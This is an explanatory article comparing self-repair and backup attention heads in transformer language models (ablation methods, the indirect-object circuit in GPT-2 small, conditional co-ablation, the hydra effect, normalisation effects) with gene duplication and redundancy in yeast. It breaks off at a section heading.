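# Backup Attention Heads and Self-Repair in Neural Networks Compared with Gene Duplication

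## What is being compared: network components, genes and the loss of either

Self-repair in a neural network is the partial recovery of an output after an experimenter disables one of the network's components. Components later in the network change their contributions and make up for some of what the disabled one supplied. Genomes show a similar-looking effect. An organism that loses a gene often grows almost normally if its DNA holds a duplicate of that gene.

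One network case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a small set of components, three of which copy the right name into the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other components, which had contributed little until then, supplied the name instead.

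The yeast case involves two genes, BDF1 and BDF2, whose proteins help control the activity of other genes. *Why are essential genes essential?*, a review of yeast genetics, reports that deleting either one has no apparent effect, while deleting both kills the cell.

Self-repair and gene duplication both break the common rule of inference that a part does nothing if removing it changes nothing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the problem to the hidden assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. How much more the two cases share depends on what the parts are and what it means to remove one.

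### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum from which each later part of the model takes its input and to which it adds its output.

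Twelve layers add to the stream in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Wang and colleagues describe a head by two matrices. One determines how much the head attends to each earlier position, and the other determines what it writes into the stream given the positions it attends to. A head that copies names puts most of its weight on "Mary" and writes a vector that raises the score of "Mary" as the next word.

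McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the whole process as a sum. If z is the stream, a the output of a layer's heads and m the output of its MLP, then after layer l

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, dividing it by a measure of the stream's size, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often report the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

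Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is approximately a sum of contributions from every component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's contribution to the logit of the correct next token its direct effect. The total effect is the change in that logit when the component is removed and everything after it is free to change. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair by later components has made up the other 0.3.

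Removing a component usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number during normalisation and every remaining contribution grows. If the divisor falls by about 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, even though no head or MLP has changed its output. Some self-repair therefore comes from this rescaling, which has no obvious counterpart in a cell.

### Three ways to remove a component

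Interpretability researchers call removing a network component "ablation". They leave the component in place but replace its output with another value as the model runs. The choice of value affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant background, and zeroing removes that background along with the signal. They found the results noisy. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly objects that zeros can cause disruptions that never arise when the network runs normally.

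Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the set must vary in whatever the researcher wants to remove. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed information about which name appeared in a position but kept the information that a name belonged there.

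Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different text. The replacement is a value the model actually produces, but it carries content from the other text. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers this way, drawing replacements from 15 alternative prompts. The ablated layer's direct effect averaged near zero but varied widely between replacements.

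Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take a pair of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and its false twin, and record the activation of one neuron on each. With m the midpoint of the two activations, Δ the twin's activation minus the original's, and v the value written in, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes exactly the signal that separates the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one, so that m is 1 and Δ is −6. Setting its activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1/3, which removes the signal and adds a third of the opposite one. If the neuron's average over a data set is 1.6, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.2 and leaves a fifth of the signal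 in place. With resampling, the dose depends on the neuron's activation on the other text. Two experiments described as "removing" a component may therefore have done quite different things to it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated the same three name-copying heads as Wang and colleagues. The margin between the two names changed by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, compared with the 5% Wang and colleagues found. Gong and colleagues zeroed the heads instead of averaging them, but their average margin in the intact model was also lower, so the method of ablation may not explain the whole difference.

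### Genes, duplicates and knockouts

A gene here means a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein. The cell transcribes the gene into messenger RNA, a short-lived working copy, and builds the protein from that copy. Proteins catalyse reactions, bind to one another and control how often the cell transcribes particular genes. The amount of a protein can therefore change while its gene stays the same.

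Gene duplication leaves a genome with two copies of a gene where it had one. The event can copy a small stretch of DNA or the entire genome. *Non-redundant roles for paralogous proteins in the yeast glucose-sensing pathway* defines paralogs as pairs of genes descended from one parental gene, and adds that one member of a pair typically loses its function over time. Baker's yeast still has roughly 530 pairs. Dandage and Landry (2019) explain in *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells* that each paralog can mask an inactivating mutation in the other until their functions diverge.

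A knockout eliminates a gene's function and, like ablation, can be done in more than one way. An experimenter can delete the whole gene, so the cell makes no messenger RNA from it, or introduce a small mutation that makes the protein nonfunctional but may leave a faulty messenger RNA behind. The experimenter then measures a trait, usually growth in yeast studies.

Most yeast gene knockouts have little effect. Only about 1,200 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are essential, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Cell's Backup Genetic Instructions* (2016). Backups don't explain all the nonessential genes. *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation* reports that over 66% of deletions have little or no detectable effect on growth in a single rich medium, mainly because many genes matter only under other conditions. Even BDF1 is not entirely dispensable,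 because cells without it tolerate salt poorly.

The same doubt applies to network experiments. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that researchers are more likely to find redundancy when they study a narrow part of a model's training data, and sentences about Mary and John are a very narrow part. Two heads that seem interchangeable on those sentences may differ on other text.

A better test in either field is to remove both components together. Geneticists compare the effect of a double loss with the effect expected from the two single losses, and call the difference epistasis. Gong and colleagues compute a similar quantity for heads by ablating two together and subtracting the effect of ablating each alone. When they ablated the name-copying heads together with the eight documented backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. This excess is hard to explain if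 the heads were simply useless on these sentences.

### Four things that "redundancy" can mean

A surplus shows that two parts affect the same function but not how they do so, and "redundancy" can refer to at least four different arrangements.

The simplest case is a pair of identical copies. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, use "pure redundancy" only for components that have the same functions in every context. A gene and its new duplicate come close to this. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would favour perfectly redundant modules in a network.

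Much more often, different parts overlap in some functions and differ in others, which Whitacre and Bender call degeneracy. Such parts can replace each other in some conditions but not in others. A single system can contain both arrangements. *A Highly Redundant Gene Network Controls Assembly of the Outer Spore Wall* describes distinct processes in yeast that compensate for one another, as well as six sets of paralogs whose joint deletion reduced a marker of the finished wall by at least 45%. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, a paper about the brain, calls it a common misconception that a degenerate system must compensate when an experimenter removes a part, and also a misconception that failure to compensate proves there was no overlap.

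Some parts respond to damage. In a small fraction of yeast paralog pairs, deleting one gene leads the cell to make more of the other's product. Columbia University's *In Case of Mutation, Many of Our Genes Have a Backup Plan* describes another such response, transcriptional adaptation, in which a disabling mutation in one gene raises the activity of related genes, and reports that it is widespread in the human and mouse genomes. Other changes only look like responses. Dandage and Landry describe paralogous proteins that compete for the same binding partners. When one disappears, the other binds the freed partners, and the cell need not have detected the loss. Ahmad and colleagues make a comparable claim about networks, that an apparent reaction to ablation is a fixed opposition between components that existed before the ablation.

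Finally, evolution or further training can rebuild a function. *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* followed yeast strains that had each lost a gene and then evolved in the laboratory. All three lines lacking the ribosomal gene RPL6B gained extra copies of a chromosome arm carrying its near-identical duplicate, RPL6A. This was the experiment's only clear case of evolution using a duplicate in this way. The network counterpart would be to ablate a head, resume training, and find that another head had taken over its function.

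### What stays fixed

That retraining experiment differs from ablation in a way that matters throughout the comparison with genes. A network has weights, the numbers that training sets, and activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text. An ordinary ablation experiment overwrites some activations and leaves every weight alone. Gong and colleagues describe the models in their set-up as "frozen". If the experimenter removes the ablation, the model runs exactly as it did before. Ablation involves no learning or selection, so even a thousand ablations leave the model no better at coping with the next one.

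A toy example from McGrath and colleagues shows how a frozen system can compensate for a lost component. An input u reaches the output y through a component x, which normally passes it on unchanged, so x = u. A second component f receives both x and u, and y = x + f. Component f outputs 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. In the intact system, f contributes nothing and y = u. If x is forced to 0, f outputs u, so y is still u. The rule for f has not changed. It already covered a missing x, and f could output u because it also received u by a second route. Any compensation seen under ablation must likewise have been implicit in the weights when training stopped.

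A yeast knockout experiment mixes two timescales that the network experiment separates. Within a cell's lifetime, the rest of the genome is almost fixed, so shifts in protein levels or binding should be compared with shifts in activations. Over many generations, cells mutate, faster-growing ones take over, and the genome changes, as it did in the lines without RPL6B. In a network, only retraining is comparable to this. A head that takes over after retraining may not have been able to do so before, so it is not evidence that the original model had a backup.

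Interpretability researchers have borrowed vocabulary from genetics. Wang and colleagues call their interventions knockouts, and *Unboxing the Black Box* treats "ablation" and "knockout" as synonyms. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) instead compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which damage a region of the brain to find out what it does. All of these comparisons are based on similar methods, which provide little evidence about whether the surviving parts are alike.

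Genes and attention heads seem to come by their backups quite differently. BDF2 can stand in for BDF1 because a cell once copied the DNA of their common ancestral gene, which is why the two resemble each other. Two attention heads can end up writing the same name without any copying. They ordinarily begin training with different random weights, and the same data can push both towards the same useful output. The function then survives the loss of the head that normally performs it, but it is far from clear that one head has passed anything to the other. The question behind the comparison is whether this kind of persistence has anything in common with replication, or only produces the same result when someone removes a part.

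## Backup heads in a circuit that completes names

Wang and colleagues call the task behind the Mary and John example indirect object identification. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary, the indirect object, is the right next word. A short procedure finds it by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the name that remains. Wang's team found that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads perform most of the computation for this task. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. Over 100,000 such sentences, the full model scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one, and it scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them.

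### From the repeated name to the answer

A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both starting from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer.

First, a few early heads attend from the second "John" to the first "John", or to the word just after it, and write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. At the final word, "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend back to the second "John" and read this information. Their output makes later heads attend less to "John". By substituting outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the position of the first "John" influences the answer more than twice as much as the name itself.

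The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend from "to" back to the names. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and they copy what they attend to. To test the copying, the researchers passed many names through each head's output matrix. The input name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

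Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. These are the negative name movers.

The three-step procedure only approximates what the model does. If the words "Mary was happy" come between the two clauses, both names occur twice and the procedure has no name left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. They found that the model reuses all the heads of the original circuit on such sentences, with some extra connections between them.

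### What makes up for the name movers

Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin between "Mary" and "John". In the intact model, the three name movers contributed 2.52, eight backup name movers 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the researchers zeroed the name movers, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The margin therefore fell by only 0.28, although the name movers had contributed 2.52.

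Gong's team credits the backups with this recovery, but by the team's own figures the backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17. Those other heads include the negative name movers, which matter a good deal.

The backups become important once the name movers are ablated. Ablating all eight backups in the intact model lowers the margin by 0.30. Ablating them together with the name movers lowers it by 1.30, although the effects of ablating the eleven heads individually add up to only 0.67. *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also reproduced the backup effect by ablating whole groups of heads.

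Head 10.6, for example, puts 0.29 of its attention from the final word on the right name, yet it adds only 0.07 to the margin while the name movers are working. Without them it adds 0.21, but this increase of 0.14 replaces only a small part of the missing 2.52. Ahmad and colleagues didn't detect a clear response in 10.6 when they swapped the two names' signals in heads 9.6 and 9.9 instead of zeroing the heads.

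Wang and colleagues chose as backups the eight heads outside the circuit's other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, and they describe this choice as arbitrary. Two of the eight, 9.7 and 9.0, cannot respond to the ablation because they are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0. They therefore receive the same input whether or not the name movers are working. Any growth in their measured contribution must come from later in the model, for example from the final normalisation.

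Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, provide a more direct check by measuring how much the margin depends on a head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers ablated. The table shows their results beside the attention patterns that Wang's team found.

| Head | Attention from the final word | Head's effect on the margin once the name movers are gone |
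|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | mainly "Mary" | changes by 0.02 at most |
| 10.1 | mainly "Mary" | changes by 0.02 at most |
| 10.10 | mainly "Mary" | changes by 0.02 at most |
| 10.6 | mainly "Mary" | rises by 0.10 |
| 11.9 | both names equally | rises by 0.07 |
| 10.2 | both names equally | rises from 0.05 to 0.31 |
| 11.2 | more to "John" | goes from −0.36 to 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly respond, and look more like weak name movers that work all the time. The largest changes are in heads 10.2 and 11.2, which don't single out the right name in the intact model. Resemblance therefore poorly predicts which heads in this circuit will compensate, though it is the usual reason to expect one duplicate gene to cover for another.

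### Copying more and suppressing less

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the negative head 10.7 does across ordinary text. When earlier components predict a token that already appears in the context, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. This is called copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

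The evidence comes partly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten the head suppresses most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head's strongest match is that same token earlier in the text. McDougall and colleagues then stripped the head of everything except these two behaviours and compared the result with ablating its direct output altogether. If D is the average distance between the altered model's predictions and the original ones, the share of the head's effect that the stripped version preserves is

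1 − D(stripped)/D(ablated).

This came to 76.9%, so the head has one main job, and lowering the score of "Mary" is an instance of it.

Suppression by head 10.7 also produces self-repair. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and 10.7 then subtracts some of it. When the name movers are ablated, there is less to suppress, so 10.7 subtracts less. If a negative head's contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.4 after the ablation and a backup's goes from 0.1 to 0.7, each has raised the margin by 0.6. McDougall's team measured each later head's share of the self-repair as its gain divided by the total gain of all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

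The name movers' output affects the two kinds of head in opposite ways. It draws the negative heads' attention towards the name and pushes the backups' attention away from it. Ablating the name movers undoes both effects, so the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy more of it, and the negative heads attend to it less and suppress less. A negative head is active throughout, whereas a backup of the ideal kind does little until the ablation. (Ahmad's team argues that the backups are counterweights too.)

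Some of the negative heads' behaviour depends on the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary". It is less clear what the backups respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed that part from the backups' input, most of them behaved much as before, so something else in the name movers' output seems to control them.

Head 10.7 doesn't fully fit the simple account either. Suppressing "Mary" less can raise its contribution to zero at most, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it supports the right name by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. It may be suppressing "John" instead, which would also widen the margin.

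The negative heads' share of the compensation could well be larger than 39%. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablating the two negative heads raised the margin by 2.27, but ablating them together with the name movers raised it by only 0.14. Ablating the name movers therefore lowered the margin by 2.13 when the negative heads were also ablated, compared with 0.28 in Gong's experiment, where the negative heads were left in place. The comparison is rough because the sentences and ablation methods differ, but the negative heads appear to offset much of the effect of ablating the name movers.

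Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also compensate for each other. Head 10.7 lowers a token's score first, which leaves less for 11.10 to suppress. Head 11.10 suppresses more if an experimenter ablates 10.7, so some of the total suppression remains.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang's team found the backups by ablating heads they already understood and seeing what changed. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general method, conditional co-ablation. It starts from a primary set S, here the three name movers, and ablates every other head u twice: once in the intact model and once with S already ablated. Write z₀ for the intact model's logits, z(S) for the logits after ablating S, and so on. The two effects of ablating u are

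δ(u) = z₀ − z(u)

δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u),

and the head's score is

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

E measures the size of a change in the logits and doesn't require anyone to specify the right answer. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it, averaged over the test sentences. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and an ablation lowers one logit by 1, E is 0.25. If the ablation lowers both by 1, the probabilities don't change and E is zero.

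A head scores high only if ablating it has a larger effect after S is removed. A head that is equally important with and without S scores about zero, as does an irrelevant one.

The reason for ablating twice is that a backup can be invisible in the intact model. Gong's team proves this with a small example. Let b and n be the outputs of two heads, both equal to 1, and let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its ablation. The logits are

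z = z(base) + [q + (1 − q)b]w,

where w is the change in logits that produces the right answer. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and neither does nudging it slightly. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so b alone now supplies w and ablating it destroys the answer. Ablating n still does nothing. In the intact model, the backup and the irrelevant head have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated, so no score that uses only those three quantities can separate them.

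Another proposition identifies what the second round of ablations adds. It concerns interactions, the excess effects of joint ablation that correspond to epistasis. The group results above give an example if the name movers count as one component and the backups as another:

1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

Ablating the backups causes a drop of 0.30 when the name movers are intact and 1.02 when they have been removed, so removing the name movers increases the backups' effect by the same 0.72.

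With three separate name movers, a candidate head can interact with each of them, with each pair, and with all three at once, which makes seven interactions. The proposition states that

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S.

The proof uses the fact that the effect of ablating any set of heads is the sum of the single-head effects and the interactions within that set. Subtracting the effect of ablating S from the effect of ablating S and u together cancels every term that doesn't involve u. Subtracting u's own effect then leaves the seven interactions between u and heads in S. The method therefore gives their total without measuring each one, although interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

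### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and used the AUC to measure how highly the eight known backups placed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the best standard importance score computed on the intact model, a gradient-based one, reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so subtracting its effect in the intact model improves the ranking considerably. Even so, the top eight heads in the conditional co-ablation ranking included only four of the eight backups.

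To test whether the method would find the same heads after any comparable damage, the researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these trios as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40. The result depends on which heads are missing, and the amount of damage doesn't explain it.

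The test also risks being circular, because Wang's team had identified the backups by a very similar ablation. Gong's team therefore drew up a second list without ablating the name movers. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head alone.

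Backups in this circuit can be fairly easy to find in the intact model even when they are not detected by the usual importance scores. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 on the original list. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing the task. Neither measure is among the three quantities that the proof covers.

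To test whether the selected heads produce the repair, the researchers ablated the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the ablation. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Holding the eight known backups fixed instead lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

Adding the top eight also made the circuit a better explanation of the model. Removing the name movers should affect a complete circuit just as it affects the whole model. Without the backups, the two effects differed by 0.47 logits. The difference was 0.30 with the known backups and 0.24 with the top eight. However, this tests only the removal of the name movers. Wang and colleagues had searched for the combinations of ablated heads for which their full circuit matched the model worst, and found differences of up to 3.09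 logits, or 87% of the model's original margin.

### Other models, and what the method must be told

No other model has a comparable list of known backups, so the wider tests are indirect. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary set, each with three kinds of input. They measured how much each head contributed to repair by fixing its output at the original value. Heads with higher scores tended to contribute more in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

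They also tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They ablated the four heads most responsible for this, then ten more picked by conditional co-ablation. In every model, adding these ten did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as adding ten random heads. But random heads are a weak baseline. Taking the next ten heads of the same type did more damage than the method's picks in three of the eight models, and a gradient-based score did slightly better on average (6.9 times the random damage, against 6.7). Conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter after an ablation in larger models, but so far it has a clear advantage over simpler methods only in the name circuit.

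The method requires the primary set of heads and sentences that elicit the behaviour. Missing heads affect its accuracy less than wrong ones. The AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.74.

Self-repair also makes it harder to choose the primary set. Head 9.9 is the strongest name mover by one of the measures that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. When the model runs on a sentence with unrelated names, restoring the head's normal output raises the margin by 2.58. Replacing its output when the model runs on the normal sentence lowers the margin by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth among the 144 heads. A researcher who ranked heads by ablating them one at a time could easily leave it out of the primary set.

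## The hydra effect and self-repair across ordinary text

The two measures of head 9.9 give different estimates of its importance. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar discrepancy for whole layers of a much larger language model, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each of its 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs in two ways.

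### A direct effect larger than the total effect

One measure was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, such as "baseball". They calculated this with the normalisation divisor kept at its value in the intact model. The other measure was the total effect on that logit when they ablated the layer by resampling.

For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes both what it adds to the logit and any information that later layers use from it. Leaving normalisation aside, later layers must have raised their combined contribution to make up the difference.

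McGrath's team looked for these changes by ablating one layer and recalculating the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed far more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace lost ones. In a footnote, they concede that the name isn't quite accurate, because the model still loses something on average and sometimes only one head grows in importance.

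The later MLPs changed too. In the intact model, several of them lowered the logit of the top-ranked token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The researchers call this lowering erasure. Their toy system for self-repair, in which y = x + f and x normally equals the input u, becomes a model of erasure if f follows a different rule:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

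Under erasure, y is always 0 instead of u. Ablating x therefore has no total effect in either case, although its direct effect is u in both. f's contribution also rises by u in both, from −u to 0 under erasure and from 0 to u under self-repair. As with the negative heads and backups in the name circuit, only f's contribution before the ablation distinguishes the two.

### How much of the logit came back

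For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer across all 1,209 prompts. In the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the team fitted a line to each layer's results, the slope was always below one past layer 13, so compensation grew with the size of the loss but did not fully offset it.

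The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The response was therefore highly predictable from prompt to prompt, but this doesn't mean that 92% of the logit was restored. The relationship was weak at both ends of the model. Early layers have almost no direct effect to replace, though ablating them does a lot of damage because so much later computation depends on them. The last few layers have little after them that could respond.

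The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. Attention layers played a considerably larger part after early ablations, but by layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all the compensation came from MLPs that erased less. The most predictable case of self-repair in the experiment therefore involved very little takeover by other heads. Attention layer 20 behaved somewhat like a duplicate gene, because it provided more of what the ablated layer had provided. An MLP that erases less is not a duplicate of the lost layer, since it pushed the logit the other way in the intact model.

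Layer 20 replaced part of the lost logit, but McGrath and colleagues didn't establish whether it also replaced information that other layers would have used. They did rule out dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, as an explanation of the effect, because this model was trained without it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are a coarse unit to ablate, and factual prompts are a small part of the text a language model processes. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda addressed both limitations by ablating individual heads in several model families on general text. For most models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They also measured the logit of the correct next token, whether or not the model ranked it first.

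Their definition is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, ΔDE is −0.5 and Δlogit is −0.2, so self-repair is

−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

If the logit changes by −0.8 instead, the formula gives −0.3. Removing the head lowered the correct token's logit by more than the head's own contribution because later components also did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

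Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. The researchers therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in both large and small models. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer did. The heads and the MLP of each Pythia layer work in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer, and only the final normalisation can compensate for its loss.

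### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect for a head in the last layer. Let r be the final residual stream, L the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit, and S the normalisation divisor. The logit is the product of r and L, divided by S:

logit = (r · L)/S.

Ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′. The new logit is

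(r · L + ΔH · L)/S′.

The term (ΔH · L)/S is ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect measured with the original divisor. The change in the logit is therefore

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

The second bracket is the part of the logit that remains after the ablation. If the divisor shrinks, S/S′ is greater than one and that part grows in proportion. For the same head, with a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, self-repair is 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29, so normalisation alone could account for almost all of the 0.3.

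The divisor tends to shrink because a head that raises the correct token's logit usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components that raise it, so replacing the head's output with something unrelated leaves a smaller sum. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the divisor fixed, which removes this source of repair from the measurement, or avoiding zero ablation.

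They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. For each selected token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect and capped the result between 0 and 100%. Without the selection and the caps, tokens with a direct effect near zero gave enormous ratios. But the caps make the average hard to interpret. It would be 30% whether normalisation replaced 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. The researchers say the second reading is partly right, because the repair often exceeded the direct effect.

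The 30% is also a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of self-repair. If the direct effect were 0.5 and self-repair were 0.3, normalisation would supply 30% of 0.5, or 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

The amount of repair measured also depends on the score used. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it multiplies the margin between two tokens by that factor too. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to the 3.56-logit margin between names in GPT-2 small. Experiments that measure a margin should therefore find less repair by normalisation than those that measure a single logit.

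Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation had a much smaller effect in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the margin between "true" and "false" as the answer to a factual statement, and calculated that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Some neurons' contributions also changed sign. In Gemma 2, one neuron's contribution to the correct answers, summed over a true statement and its false counterpart, went from −2.1 to 1.1. Normalisation can't explain this change of sign, because dividing by a smaller number can enlarge a negative contribution but can't make it positive.

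However, their intervention swapped the signals for "true" and "false" in one or two neurons, and a swap doesn't tend to shrink the stream. The stream grew slightly on true statements in two of the models. The 4.5% therefore doesn't refute the earlier estimate for heads under ordinary ablation, but it does show that substantial compensation can occur with almost no help from normalisation.

### Erasure and anti-erasure

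Erasure in a real model is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it contributes −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If ablating the early component also brings the later one's contribution to zero, the logit falls by 0.3x. The early component's direct effect was x, so self-repair is

−0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

Rushing and Nanda call this loss of erasure "anti-erasure". Anti-erasure requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If both responded separately to a third component, ablating the earlier component would leave the −0.7x in place, and the logit would fall by the full x. Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues found in attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, produces the same kind of repair.

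McGrath's team had seen erasure only in whole MLPs. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so Rushing and Nanda could measure each neuron separately. They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which that MLP compensated most. The neuron that compensated most on each token had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The MLP as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure inside it.

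A few neurons can account for a large share of the repair. Each layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but after one head was ablated, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer changed slightly, and these changes largely cancelled out. The gains of the few most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

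The most helpful neurons also changed from prompt to prompt. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. The head therefore has no particular backup neuron, whereas in yeast the same gene, BDF2, compensates for the loss of BDF1 in every cell.

### Partial, noisy and sometimes excessive

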